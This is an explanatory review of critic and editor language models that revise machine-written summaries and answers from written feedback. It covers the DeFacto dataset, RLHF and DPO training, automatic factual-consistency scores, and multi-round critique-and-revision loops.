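# Critic and editor models: revising generated text from feedback to match human values

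## Drafts, critiques and revisions

Critic and editor models are language models that improve text generated by a language model. The critic describes what is wrong with the text, and the editor revises it based on that critique. From around 2022, researchers trained such pairs to remove factual errors from news summaries, and later to improve answers to many kinds of questions. Some researchers present the method as a way to make generated text match what people want or value.

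*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a draft, a critique and a revision from DeFacto, the paper's dataset of machine-written news summaries with human corrections. A model summarized a BBC story about a wildlife film in which snakes chase an iguana. Press reports had suggested that the film-makers faked the chase, and the BBC denied it. The model's draft was one sentence, which stated that the BBC had "strongly refuted" the claims about the iguana scene in Planet Earth II. A human annotator compared the draft with the story and wrote two kinds of critique. The first was an explanation of why the draft was wrong: "Planet Earth II was not mentioned in the source text." The second was an instruction for changing it: "Remove the information about Planet Earth II from the summary." The annotator then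 wrote the revision by removing the name and leaving the rest of the sentence nearly unchanged.

The draft was in fact right that the chase came from Planet Earth II. The BBC's online story, headlined *Planet Earth: Iguana chase scene was not faked, says BBC*, names the series in its first sentence, but the text in DeFacto starts with the second. This is probably because DeFacto takes its articles from XSum. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles, using each article's introductory sentence as its summary. As *XL-Sum* (2021) notes, only the rest of the article served as input. A model trained on such data learns to guess what the missing sentence said, including names.

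So the fault in the draft is that the source does not support the series name. Factual consistency, which DeFacto's annotators checked, means that the source document supports everything in the summary, regardless of what is true outside it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separate extrinsic errors, which add something that is not in the source, from intrinsic errors, which misrepresent something that is. The series name is extrinsic. They would accept such an addition if it were true, but found that over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their sample were false. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, instead found that much of the unsupported content was true and sometimes useful as background. A strict critic will therefore remove some good information along with the bad, which may be acceptable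 when readers have only the source to check against.

### Notation and names

Write $x$ for the prompt or source document, $y_0$ for the draft, $c$ for the critique and $y_1$ for the revision. A critic takes $x$ and $y_0$ and writes $c$. An editor takes $x$, $y_0$ and $c$ and writes $y_1$. A joint editor does both jobs in one go, first the critique and then the revision:

$$p(c, y_1 \mid x, y_0) = p(c \mid x, y_0)\; p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$$

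The critic supplies the first factor on the right, and the editor supplies the second. In a joint editor, one network supplies both. When the models are separate, a person can write $c$ by hand without changing the editor, and so find out whether the critic or the editor is failing.

Names for these models vary across papers. DeFacto's are the most confusing, because Liu and colleagues call the editor the "Editing model" and use "Editor" for the joint editor. HelpSteer3, a later project on open-ended answers, has a "Feedback model" and an "Edit model", and other papers call the editor an actor or a refiner. The division of work also varies. In *RL4F* (2023), a small model writes the critiques while GPT-3 both drafts and revises, whereas Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained one model for all of these tasks. The editor in *EnGRICH* (2026) is whichever model wrote the candidate answers, and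 it receives two drafts with one critique. In that paper and in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the tag "critics" marks the text of the critique, not the model that wrote it. Symbols vary too. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) write $c$ for the source document in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, and papers on preference learning often use $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two rival answers, neither of which is a revision of the other.

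### How the models learn

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Researchers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. For a critic, the input is $x$ with $y_0$ and the target is a human critique. For an editor, the input also contains $c$, and the target is a human revision. The method's weakness, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out, is that it does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from minor ones, such as picking the wrong synonym.

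Preference pairs bring in a notion of better and worse. A pair consists of two texts for the same prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and a person's verdict that $y_w$ is the better one. From many pairs, researchers train a reward model, which gives any text a number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first text:

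$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two texts have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one text's reward is higher by 2, its chance rises to about 88%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Training fits the reward function $r$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

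Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model in the place of the human. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually one called PPO) shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, the KL term measures how much their output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on texts like those it was trained on. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized more and more strongly against a reward model, their labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers'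 preferences.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using 40 contractors, about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

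Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, a model $\pi^*$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

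The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the two models. Give each text the score

$$s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

which is positive when the model in training gives the text a higher probability than the frozen copy does. The loss for one pair is then

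$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over all the pairs.

Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarization and short dialogue. DPO suits work on revisions because a draft and its revision already form a preference pair, provided that the revision is better.

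### How researchers score a revision

ROUGE measures how many words two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Correcting the 18-word iguana draft by removing "in Planet Earth II" leaves 14 words, all of which occur in the draft. ROUGE-1 between the two texts is therefore $2 \times 14 / (18 + 14)$, or 87.5 on the usual scale of 100, so the faulty draft scores almost as high as the correction itself would. Maynez and colleagues show a worse case, a summary in which the Conservative Zac Goldsmith became "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and won an election that had not yet taken place. It scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the best system in their comparison averaged 38.4, though the summary's ROUGE-2 score was poor, at 6.1. ROUGE is also a weak guide to what readers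 like. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched their labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from fine-tuned models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model they had trained with human feedback.

Two automatic scores measure factual consistency directly. DAE breaks a summary into grammatical links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject, and a trained model decides whether the source supports each link. Liu and colleagues use the share of supported links as the score, so a fully supported summary gets 1. On the iguana draft, the links to "Planet Earth II" should fail and the others should pass. For QAFactEval, one model writes questions about the summary's content, another answers them from the source, and the score reflects how well those answers match the summary. QAFactEval scores can be well above 1. Neither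 score is conclusive, since even the summaries that DeFacto's annotators corrected by hand average 0.90 rather than 1 on DAE, and 2.54 on QAFactEval.

Open-ended answers may have no source to check against, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model prompted to score or compare texts. A typical prompt, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives the judge two chatbots' answers to one question and asks for a brief summary of the reasoning, then a choice of A or B. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins.

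A judge model's win rate is weak evidence until someone has compared the judge with human readers and with simple rules, such as picking the longest text. In an early trial, Scheurer and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 write five revisions of each summary, then asked the same model, in five different wordings, which one best incorporated the feedback. People preferred its pick to a random revision 56% of the time (±3 points). Picking the longest revision did better, at 65%.

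### From ratings to written feedback

Before 2022, most work on learning from human feedback relied on comparisons or ratings. These are quick to collect, and a reward model can learn a good deal from them. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But a score only ranks texts and doesn't identify what is wrong with them. Given a low score for the iguana summary, an editor would have to guess whether the problem was the name of the series, the verb or the length.

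Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* that a written comment conveys more information than a choice between two texts, which carries at most one bit. They wrote comments on only 100 summaries of Reddit posts, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had collected more than 64,000 comparisons for their summarizer. Scheurer's team then had a model revise the summaries based on the comments and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time.

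The result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the gain came without feedback. GPT-3 won 19% of such comparisons without fine-tuning and 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts. The written comments account for the last 7 points, in a test on 100 posts with a margin of 5 points on each figure. But in a direct contest, the model trained on revisions beat the one trained on drafts 57% of the time, so the comments probably did help. In the larger study of 2023, Scheurer and colleagues got their best summaries by using written comments and comparisons together.

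### Aligning an output and aligning a model

In this literature, aligning something means bringing it closer to what some group of people want. The group can be small. Ouyang and colleagues state that their training aligns GPT-3 with the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not with "human values" in any broader sense.

When an editor removes "Planet Earth II" from the iguana summary, it corrects that summary but does not change the summarizer, which may well name the series again if given the same article. Liu and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, arguing that users' needs differ and change, and that a new training set for each need would cost too much. Correcting outputs also works when nobody can retrain the drafting model, which *RL4F* gives as a reason to leave GPT-3 unchanged. The drawback is that the critic and the editor have to run every time.

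Aligning a model means changing its weights so that it writes different first drafts. RLHF and DPO do this when researchers apply them to the drafting model, and so does Second Thoughts, which trains a model on chains of edits that lead from a bad answer to a good one. Revisions can also serve as training data. Scheurer and colleagues use feedback to produce a better text $y_1$, then fine-tune a model to produce $y_1$ directly from $x$, without a draft or critique. Training an editor, however, leaves the drafting model unchanged. Testing whether a model itself has changed requires reading the $y_0$ it writes without the critic or editor for a prompt it has not seen.

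## A critic and an editor for factual errors in summaries

DeFacto let Liu and colleagues test separately whether written feedback helps a model correct a faulty summary and whether another model can write that feedback. They trained an editor, a critic and a joint editor on the same data and scored the revisions the same way. Later systems use larger models, and several repeat the cycle of critique and revision.

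### The dataset

The summaries in DeFacto come from Pegasus, one of the best summarization models of its time. Each is a single sentence about an article in XSum. Liu and colleagues hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them go through six steps for each summary:

1. Decide whether the article supports everything in the summary.
2. If it does not, say whether the errors are extrinsic, intrinsic or both.
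3. Write an explanation of why the summary is or is not consistent with the article.
4. Pick a sentence from the article as evidence.
5. Write an instruction for correcting the summary.
6. Edit the summary, changing no more than necessary.

The instructions had to follow one of six templates: remove, add, replace or modify a piece of information, rewrite the whole summary, or "other". A typical one reads "Replace the information about Wirral with the information about Moreton." Faulty summaries took 1.52 instructions on average, most of them to remove or replace something. (The paper contradicts itself on which kind of error annotators tended to remove.)

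The annotators found errors in 1,821 of the 2,561 summaries (71.1%). Extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the article, appeared in 58.8% of the summaries, and intrinsic errors, which distort what the article says, appeared in 22.0%. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had two more annotators label each of 100 summaries and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was moderate on whether a summary had any error (0.526) and on extrinsic errors (0.555), but low on intrinsic errors (0.190).

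In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 1,650 DeFacto summaries to build FINAL, a benchmark for locating factual errors. They did the work themselves, with a language model suggesting possible errors for them to accept or reject. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto's annotators had marked as consistent, 128 contained errors. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 78.5% of the summaries are faulty, rather than 71.1%. Only a quarter of the explanations described a single error and could be kept unchanged, and the language model's suggestions raised the total number of known errors by 31%. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that an incomplete critique can still help an editor, because any correct fix is an improvement. Missing errors are a bigger problem when researchers use the labels to measure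 how many errors a critic finds.

### What the editor gains from feedback

Liu and colleagues built their main editor from T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had already prepared it to follow written instructions. They fine-tuned it on the 701 faulty summaries in the training set. The input was one long string with the article, the draft, the instruction and the explanation, each behind a short label, and the target was the annotator's edited summary. They also trained versions with some of these parts left out, to find out what each contributes. These are the results on the faulty summaries in the test set:

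| What the editor receives | ROUGE-1 with the human edit | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing (the draft itself) | 75.98 | 0.704 | 1.837 |
| Article and draft | 77.04 | 0.835 | 2.248 |
| Draft and instruction | 87.48 | 0.857 | 2.289 |
| Article, draft and explanation | 81.83 | 0.899 | 2.437 |
| Article, draft and instruction | 88.74 | 0.904 | 2.470 |
| Article, draft, instruction and explanation | 89.22 | 0.911 | 2.465 |
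| The human edit itself | 100 | 0.905 | 2.550 |

Given a human instruction, the editor produces summaries that score about as well on DAE as the ones people wrote. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on feedback. Without any, the editor raises DAE from 0.704 to 0.835, a gain of 0.131, compared with 0.200 when it has an instruction. It also makes about two thirds of its QAFactEval gain without feedback. Apparently, 701 corrections were enough for the editor to learn what DeFacto's annotators objected to. The test was also easier because every summary contained an error, so the editor never had to decide whether to leave one alone.

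Explanations and instructions work almost equally well for factual consistency, but instructions produce results that match the human edit more closely, by 7 points. This is probably because an explanation leaves the editor to choose the fix. An editor that sees the instruction but not the article can still make the change and matches the human edit nearly as well, but its DAE score stays at 0.857. It cannot check the rest of the sentence, or the new information an instruction asks for, against the article.

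Model size mattered less than one might expect. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 scored 0.894 on DAE with human instructions and slightly outperformed the larger version on QAFactEval. T5-3B, which is the same size but was not trained to follow instructions as T0 was, scored 0.876.

Liu and colleagues also had three annotators judge each of 100 revisions made from human instructions. By majority vote, 97% were more consistent with the article than the draft was, and 91% followed the instruction. The consistency criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a revision that fixes only one of two errors passes.

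Given only the article and the draft, GPT-3.5, which had no training on DeFacto, largely wrote new summaries instead of editing the drafts. It scored 0.892 on DAE, compared with 0.835 for the trained editor, but its ROUGE-1 overlap with the human edit was 36.75, less than half that of the untouched draft. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because it asked for minimal changes but allowed a fresh summary if all the information was wrong. When GPT-3.5 also received human instructions, the overlap rose to 72.22 and DAE to 0.910. Liu and colleagues concluded that large models could write accurate summaries but were hard to restrict to small edits.

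### A trained critic in place of a person

Liu and colleagues again fine-tuned T0pp as the critic, training it to generate the human instructions. They then gave the critic's instructions to the editor trained on human instructions. The revised summaries scored 0.859 on DAE and 2.296 on QAFactEval.

Whether that is good depends on the comparison. The editor gets 0.835 and 2.248 with no critique at all, and 0.904 and 2.470 with a human instruction. The critic's share of the gain that a human instruction brings is therefore

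$$\frac{0.859 - 0.835}{0.904 - 0.835} \approx 0.35 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.296 - 2.248}{2.470 - 2.248} \approx 0.22$$

or about a third on one score and a fifth on the other. The editor is the same in both cases, so the shortfall comes from the critic.

Human annotators rated 100 of the critic's instructions. They found 39% useful for correcting the errors, 31% partly useful, and the remaining 30% not useful. They judged 24% fully equivalent to the human instruction and 45% partly equivalent.

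A comparison of wording would have hidden this. The critic's instructions have a ROUGE-1 overlap of 52.55 with the human ones, and two humans' instructions for the same summary overlap by 50.96. The figures come from different samples, but taken at face value they suggest that the critic does as well as a person. The instruction templates probably inflate both scores. Two instructions to "remove the information about" some one-word name "from the summary" share seven of their eight words and score 87.5, even if they name different things and only one is right.

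Liu and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as critics for the same T0pp editor. Although the prompt stated that the summary contained an error, GPT-3.5 replied that no editing was necessary in 23.9% of cases and GPT-4 in 1.8%. With GPT-4's instructions, the editor scored 0.860 on DAE, almost the same as with the trained critic, but 2.604 on QAFactEval, higher than both the editor with human instructions and the human edits themselves. GPT-4 is therefore about a third as helpful as a person by DAE but more helpful than a person by QAFactEval. Without human ratings of GPT-4's instructions, there is no good way to choose between these conclusions.

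### Removing an error or replacing it

The critic's instructions made the revisions more consistent with the articles, but lowered their ROUGE-1 overlap with the human edits to 75.10, slightly below that of the unedited drafts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic often proposed a different but equally good correction, since an editor can usually either remove an unsupported detail or replace it with a supported one.

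One of their examples shows how much this choice can matter. A draft reported that two teenage girls had "appeared at Teesside Crown Court accused of murdering a woman in Middlesbrough". The article mentioned only a youth court, and it placed the woman in Stephen Street. The annotator changed the two details to Teesside Youth Court and Stephen Street. Suppose another editor removes them instead and writes "Two teenage girls have appeared in court accused of murdering a woman." That version is also free of errors, and all 12 of its words occur in the annotator's 17, so its ROUGE-1 score is $2 \times 12 / (12 + 17)$, or 82.8. The draft with both errors scores higher, at $2 \times 14 / (16 + 17)$, or 84.8, because 14 of its 16 words occur in the annotator's version.

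When several annotators edited the same summary, their versions had an average ROUGE-1 overlap of 71.77 with each other. The unedited drafts had an overlap of about 76 with the human edits. The samples differ, but it seems that a second human editor would also score lower on this test than the unedited draft.

Comparing summaries with the BBC's own opening sentences is no better. Those sentences score lower on DAE (0.618) than Pegasus's summaries (0.690). When annotators corrected the summaries, the overlap with the BBC's sentences fell from 48.0 to 40.3. The edits removed names and details that Pegasus and the BBC had both included but the article text did not support. Overlap with a human edit is still useful for detecting wholesale rewriting, because the choice between removing and replacing an error is unlikely to explain a score as low as GPT-3.5's 36.75.

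### One model or two

The joint editor has access to its own critique while it revises. Liu and colleagues trained one version that begins with an instruction and another that begins with an explanation. The table compares both versions with an editor that gets no critique and with the separate critic and editor, giving the DAE score first and then the QAFactEval score.

| Method | T0pp | T0-3B | T5-3B |
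|---|---|---|---|
| Editor without critique | 0.835 / 2.248 | 0.821 / 2.168 | 0.784 / 2.063 |
| Joint editor, instruction first | 0.804 / 2.108 | 0.808 / 2.112 | 0.804 / 2.106 |
| Joint editor, explanation first | 0.867 / 2.309 | 0.838 / 2.241 | 0.796 / 2.114 |
| Separate critic and editor, with instructions | 0.859 / 2.296 | – | – |

On T0pp, a single model that explains the error before editing the summary does slightly better than two separate models. This doesn't show that the second model is unnecessary, because the two methods also use different kinds of critique, with the separate critic writing instructions instead of explanations. When both methods use instructions, the separate models do clearly better, scoring 0.859 against 0.804. Testing whether the second model also helps with explanations would require a separate critic that writes them, and that comparison is missing. Liu and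 colleagues had the critic write instructions because human instructions had helped the editor more than human explanations.

It is also unclear why writing an instruction first should be worse than writing nothing. A wrong instruction might commit the model to a wrong change, while a partly wrong explanation would leave it more room to make the right one. But that can't be the full explanation, because the separate editor also works from fallible instructions and still does better than the editor that has none. T5-3B doesn't fit the pattern either, since its instruction-first version improves on the editor without critique and has the best DAE score of the three versions. The scores are reported without margins of error, so I would not conclude much from differences of 0.01. Writing an explanation before revising is better than revising directly, and this is the only result that holds for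 all three models and both scores. Liu and colleagues compare it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model does better if it writes out its reasoning before its answer.

In a further experiment, they trained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on all 1,000 training summaries, including the 299 without known errors, for which the right output was the unchanged draft. This is closer to real use, because the model has to decide whether a summary needs correcting. The model scored 2.250 on QAFactEval, the highest of the systems they compared, though it did not score highest on DAE. It used far less training data than the others. If FINAL's error rate applies here, about 77 of the 299 "correct" examples trained the model to leave a mistake in place, so cleaner labels might have improved its results.

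HelpSteer3 later used separate models for the critic and the editor. Researchers working on summaries have tried both separate models and a single model, and some have used one set of weights with two different prompts.

### Repeating the cycle

A model that can criticize any summary can also criticize its own revisions. *SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, in which one instance of ChatGPT writes and revises summaries and another evaluates them. The evaluator chooses from a short list of suggestions (add, remove, rephrase, shorten or keep) and can stop the revisions when it rates the summary good enough. Restricting the evaluator to this list improved the results considerably, much as templates gave DeFacto's instructions a common form.

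Human judges found that about 90% of the edits followed the evaluator's suggestions. But after two or more rounds, they considered only 50–60% of the edits improvements, and the share fell as the rounds went on. The evaluator kept suggesting changes that people did not want, and the summarizer kept making them, a problem Zhang and colleagues call over-correction.

Their automatic scores are more favourable. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, a judge model's rating rose from 3.46 to 4.33 out of 5. But the judge was the evaluator from the same system, so the revisions were bound to score well. Human ratings of overall quality rose from 4.01 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. Still, the raters chose the revised summaries as their favourites 52% of the time, against 34% for ChatGPT's first versions, so the revisions probably helped a little.

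Another experiment in the same paper found that giving the model facts from the article before it wrote a summary improved factual consistency far more than critiquing the summary afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used a separate tool to extract simple facts from XSum articles and gave them to ChatGPT along with the text. This raised the DAE score of its first version from 10 to 94 out of 100. Critique and revision without those facts raised it only to 33. When ChatGPT already had the facts, critique and revision lowered the score from 94 to 90.

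*Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) deals only with factual errors. Its critic returns just a score from 1 to 5, which fits the general definition in *FactCorrector* (2026), where a critic's feedback can be either a number or text. If the score is below 5, the editor names the faulty words and the type of error before revising the summary, much like DeFacto's joint editor. The cycle stops when the critic gives a 5 or after five rounds.

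Lee and colleagues tried four language models without training any of them. On DeFacto's full test set, the best one, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.856 on DAE and 2.667 on QAFactEval, against 0.833 and 2.250 for the small joint editor that Liu and colleagues had trained. The other three scored higher than the joint editor on QAFactEval but lower on DAE. Llama was much slower than an older editor that only deletes unsupported names, taking 32 hours on four graphics processors to process the dataset, compared with 1.3 hours on one. Lee and colleagues also report an "editing success rate" of up to 98.75%, but this counts every faulty summary that the editor changed, including those it made worse.

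The clearest evidence on quality comes from a smaller test with GPT-4. Human judges read 292 edited summaries and found 203 consistent with their articles under the best prompt. About 30% still had errors after both a critic and an editor had worked on them.

Further rounds raised the average QAFactEval score, and Lee and colleagues report an improvement of about 50% between the first and last rounds. In one of their examples, the draft wrongly said that Leyton Orient lost a football match to Dagenham & Redbridge. The first revision still named the wrong winner, and only later rounds corrected it. In a second example, about a Russian bill on passports, the editor picked out the wrong words in the first round and added a confused phrase about a "brown threat". Its attempts to repair that phrase over the next two rounds moved the summary further from the draft, and the QAFactEval score fell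 from 3.86 to 1.53. The critic then classified the summary as faithful, and the revisions stopped.

How often a loop goes wrong like this depends on how well the critic distinguishes good summaries from bad ones. Lee and colleagues tested this on FRANK, a collection of machine-written summaries with human error labels. They averaged the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 0.5. On the XSum articles, their five-point critics scored between 0.67 and 0.74, while DAE, an older and much smaller tool, scored 0.84. The prompted critics were therefore a poor choice for deciding whether to stop the loop on this kind of summary.

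When Lee and colleagues ran the critic and the editor in one session, where the model could see its earlier verdict, it changed far fewer faulty summaries. Zhang and colleagues also got better results from two instances with separate prompts than from one. Each study used one underlying model for both roles, which suggests that separate contexts can help even when separate weights are unnecessary.

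Mixtral, one of the four models, picked out faulty words that barely overlapped with those human annotators had marked. Yet its revisions were about as good as when Lee and colleagues gave it the correct words, scoring 2.707 against 2.754 on QAFactEval and 0.886 against 0.880 on DAE. Both sets of revisions were better than those made without looking for faulty words. So at least part of the benefit came from making the model search for an error, whether or not it found the right one. Correct error types did help, however, raising QAFactEval from 2.456 to 2.767.

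### Errors that critics overlook

FINAL directly measures how well models perform the critic's task. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models to list every factual error in a summary and compared the lists with their own annotations. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. An editor that relied on it would not be told about roughly a third of the errors, and about a third of the errors it was told to fix would not exist.

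All four models most often missed details that are true but absent from the article, such as "Planet Earth II" in the iguana summary. To test whether the models missed these details because the details were true, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had people replace each one with a similar but false detail, such as another British city for London. The models then caught 88.1% of the false details. The article supported neither version, so a critic that was checking against the article should have treated them alike.

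The false alarms had different causes. Models often complained that a summary had left something out, although the prompt told them to check only what it stated. They also failed to recognize facts that the article implies. Telling a model that the summary contains errors made it find more of them, but it also raised so many more false alarms that the overall result was slightly worse. Asking first for a yes-or-no verdict, and for a list of errors only after a "no", had the opposite effect. Claude then found only 51% of the errors because it passed too many faulty summaries at the first step. Lee and colleagues' loop begins with a similar verdict, but it leaves a summary unrevised only if the summary gets a perfect score.

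All four models date from 2024, and later ones may well do better. But more world knowledge alone won't necessarily fix the main weakness, because a critic with more of it will recognize more unsupported details as true.

### What a correction costs

An editor can make any summary consistent with its source by deleting enough of it. DeFacto's annotators kept their changes small, but their edited summaries were still shorter than the drafts and closer to the wording of the articles. DAE and QAFactEval don't measure whether a revision has lost information.

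In *ReFeed* (2025), Yun, Oh and colleagues found that correcting factual errors can make summaries less complete. They scored summaries on faithfulness (their term for factual consistency), completeness (the share of key facts that the summary includes) and conciseness. One of the methods they tested was DCR, short for "detect, critique, refine", from *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024). DCR's training data comes from GPT-4, which is given a list of error types and writes critiques that explain each error and how to fix it. In the *ReFeed* tests, DCR raised faithfulness by 3.2 points out of 100 and lowered completeness by 3.6. ACUEval, which also targets only factual errors, raised faithfulness by 2.8 points and lowered completeness by 2.6.

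Yun and colleagues' own model revises summaries using feedback on all three qualities at once. To build its training data, they had a larger reasoning model work through such feedback, check it for errors, and revise the summary. From about 29,000 starting examples, they kept the 7,700 in which the revision improved all three qualities, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce both the reasoning and the revision. This model is a joint editor in DeFacto's sense, except that it receives outside feedback and assesses how reliable that feedback is. It improved faithfulness by 4.7 points, completeness by 13.6 and conciseness by 7.0. When a weaker model supplied the feedback, the editor's faithfulness score fell from 84.6 to 82.7, while that of a similar system without this checking step fell from 83.3 to 80.1. The same evaluation method, running on different models, supplied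 both the feedback and the final scores, which probably inflates the scores of every system compared. Yun and colleagues report that human ratings showed the same trend.

Work from 2026 mostly aims to limit what the editor changes. *LongSumEval* (2026), a system for long documents, turns questions about a summary into feedback, and its revision prompt forbids additions or deletions that aren't needed for consistency. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) blanks out selected parts of a summary and has a diffusion model fill in only those parts, though it warns that the method can still miss unsupported claims or introduce new errors. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (2026) gives feedback as questions and counts a question as valid only if an evaluating model prefers the resulting summary. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote better summaries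 this way, but some scores fell noticeably for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so more feedback does not reliably help a model whose drafts may already be good.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes the most cautious design. Several language models judge each claim, and the editor changes it only if they agree that the evidence contradicts it. In a trial on 100 news summaries, the system left the correct ones unchanged, unlike the over-correcting evaluator in the ChatGPT loop. It also changed very few of the faulty ones, and the overall factuality score rose by one point. A rule that requires a contradiction would probably leave the iguana summary unchanged too, since nothing in the BBC's article contradicts the name "Planet Earth II".

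## What makes a critique useful

Researchers judge critiques by three standards. The first is how closely a critique resembles one a person wrote about the same draft. DeFacto trained its critic this way, using human instructions as the targets. The second is whether the critique is true, specific and important, whatever an editor later does with it. The third is whether it leads to a better revision.

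Soundness and effect matter more than resemblance, which is only a proxy for them, and a poor one when critiques follow templates, as DeFacto's do. A critique can do well on soundness and poorly on effect, or the reverse.

Suppose a critic writes only "Improve the summary" about the iguana draft, and a strong editor compares the draft with the article on its own and removes "Planet Earth II". The revision is better, but not because of the critique. Now suppose a critic points out that the villain of a story has no motive, which weakens the ending, and a weak editor only changes a few adjectives. The critique is sound but has no effect, although a better editor could have used it.

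The empty critique raises a problem of credit. Let $S$ be a score for quality, and let $y_1^{\varnothing}$ be the revision that the same editor writes without any critique. The improvement from draft to revision then has two parts:

$$S(y_1) - S(y_0) = \big[S(y_1) - S(y_1^{\varnothing})\big] + \big[S(y_1^{\varnothing}) - S(y_0)\big]$$

A critique can account for only part of the improvement from draft to revision. DeFacto's human instructions account for about a third of the gain on DAE, so comparing only drafts with revisions would make the instructions look nearly three times as helpful as they were.

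The measurement is correct for the weak editor. The first bracket depends on both the editor and the critique, and it is zero for this editor. Whether that makes the critique bad depends on who reads it, since a person who wants to know what is wrong with the story would still find it valuable.

### Rewarding a critic for the revision

*RL4F* describes an early attempt to train a critic according to the revisions its critiques led to. The critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the editor was a version of GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. The critic first learned to imitate human critiques. Then it wrote its own critique, GPT-3 revised its draft in response, and the critic received a reward equal to the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L between the revision and a human-written text. PPO updated the critic's weights to make critiques with higher rewards more likely, while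 GPT-3 stayed the same.

One task was to summarize some aspect of a passage, such as the plot of a story. Saunders and colleagues had collected its 14,230 training examples. When GPT-3 received the fixed sentence "Improve the answer" in place of a critique, its revisions averaged 50.4 over the three ROUGE scores. They averaged 50.1 with a critic trained only by imitation, 52.0 with the rewarded critic and 54.8 with human critiques. So the imitating critic was no more useful than a sentence with no information about the draft, and the rewarded critic achieved about a third of the improvement that human critiques made over that sentence. ROUGE was both the reward and the main test, which favours the rewarded critic. That critic's lead on two other measures of similarity was small.

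In a second task, GPT-3 sorted lists of words alphabetically and got 63.7% right on its first attempt. The imitating critic had learned from artificial errors, which differed from those GPT-3 makes, and its critiques lowered the share to 38.9%. Training the critic with rewards raised the share to 66.1%, but "Improve the answer." did almost as well, at 65.9%. The trained critic had a clearer advantage over several rounds, leading to up to seven further corrections. Repeating the fixed sentence brought no gain, and occasionally led GPT-3 to scramble a list that was already in order.

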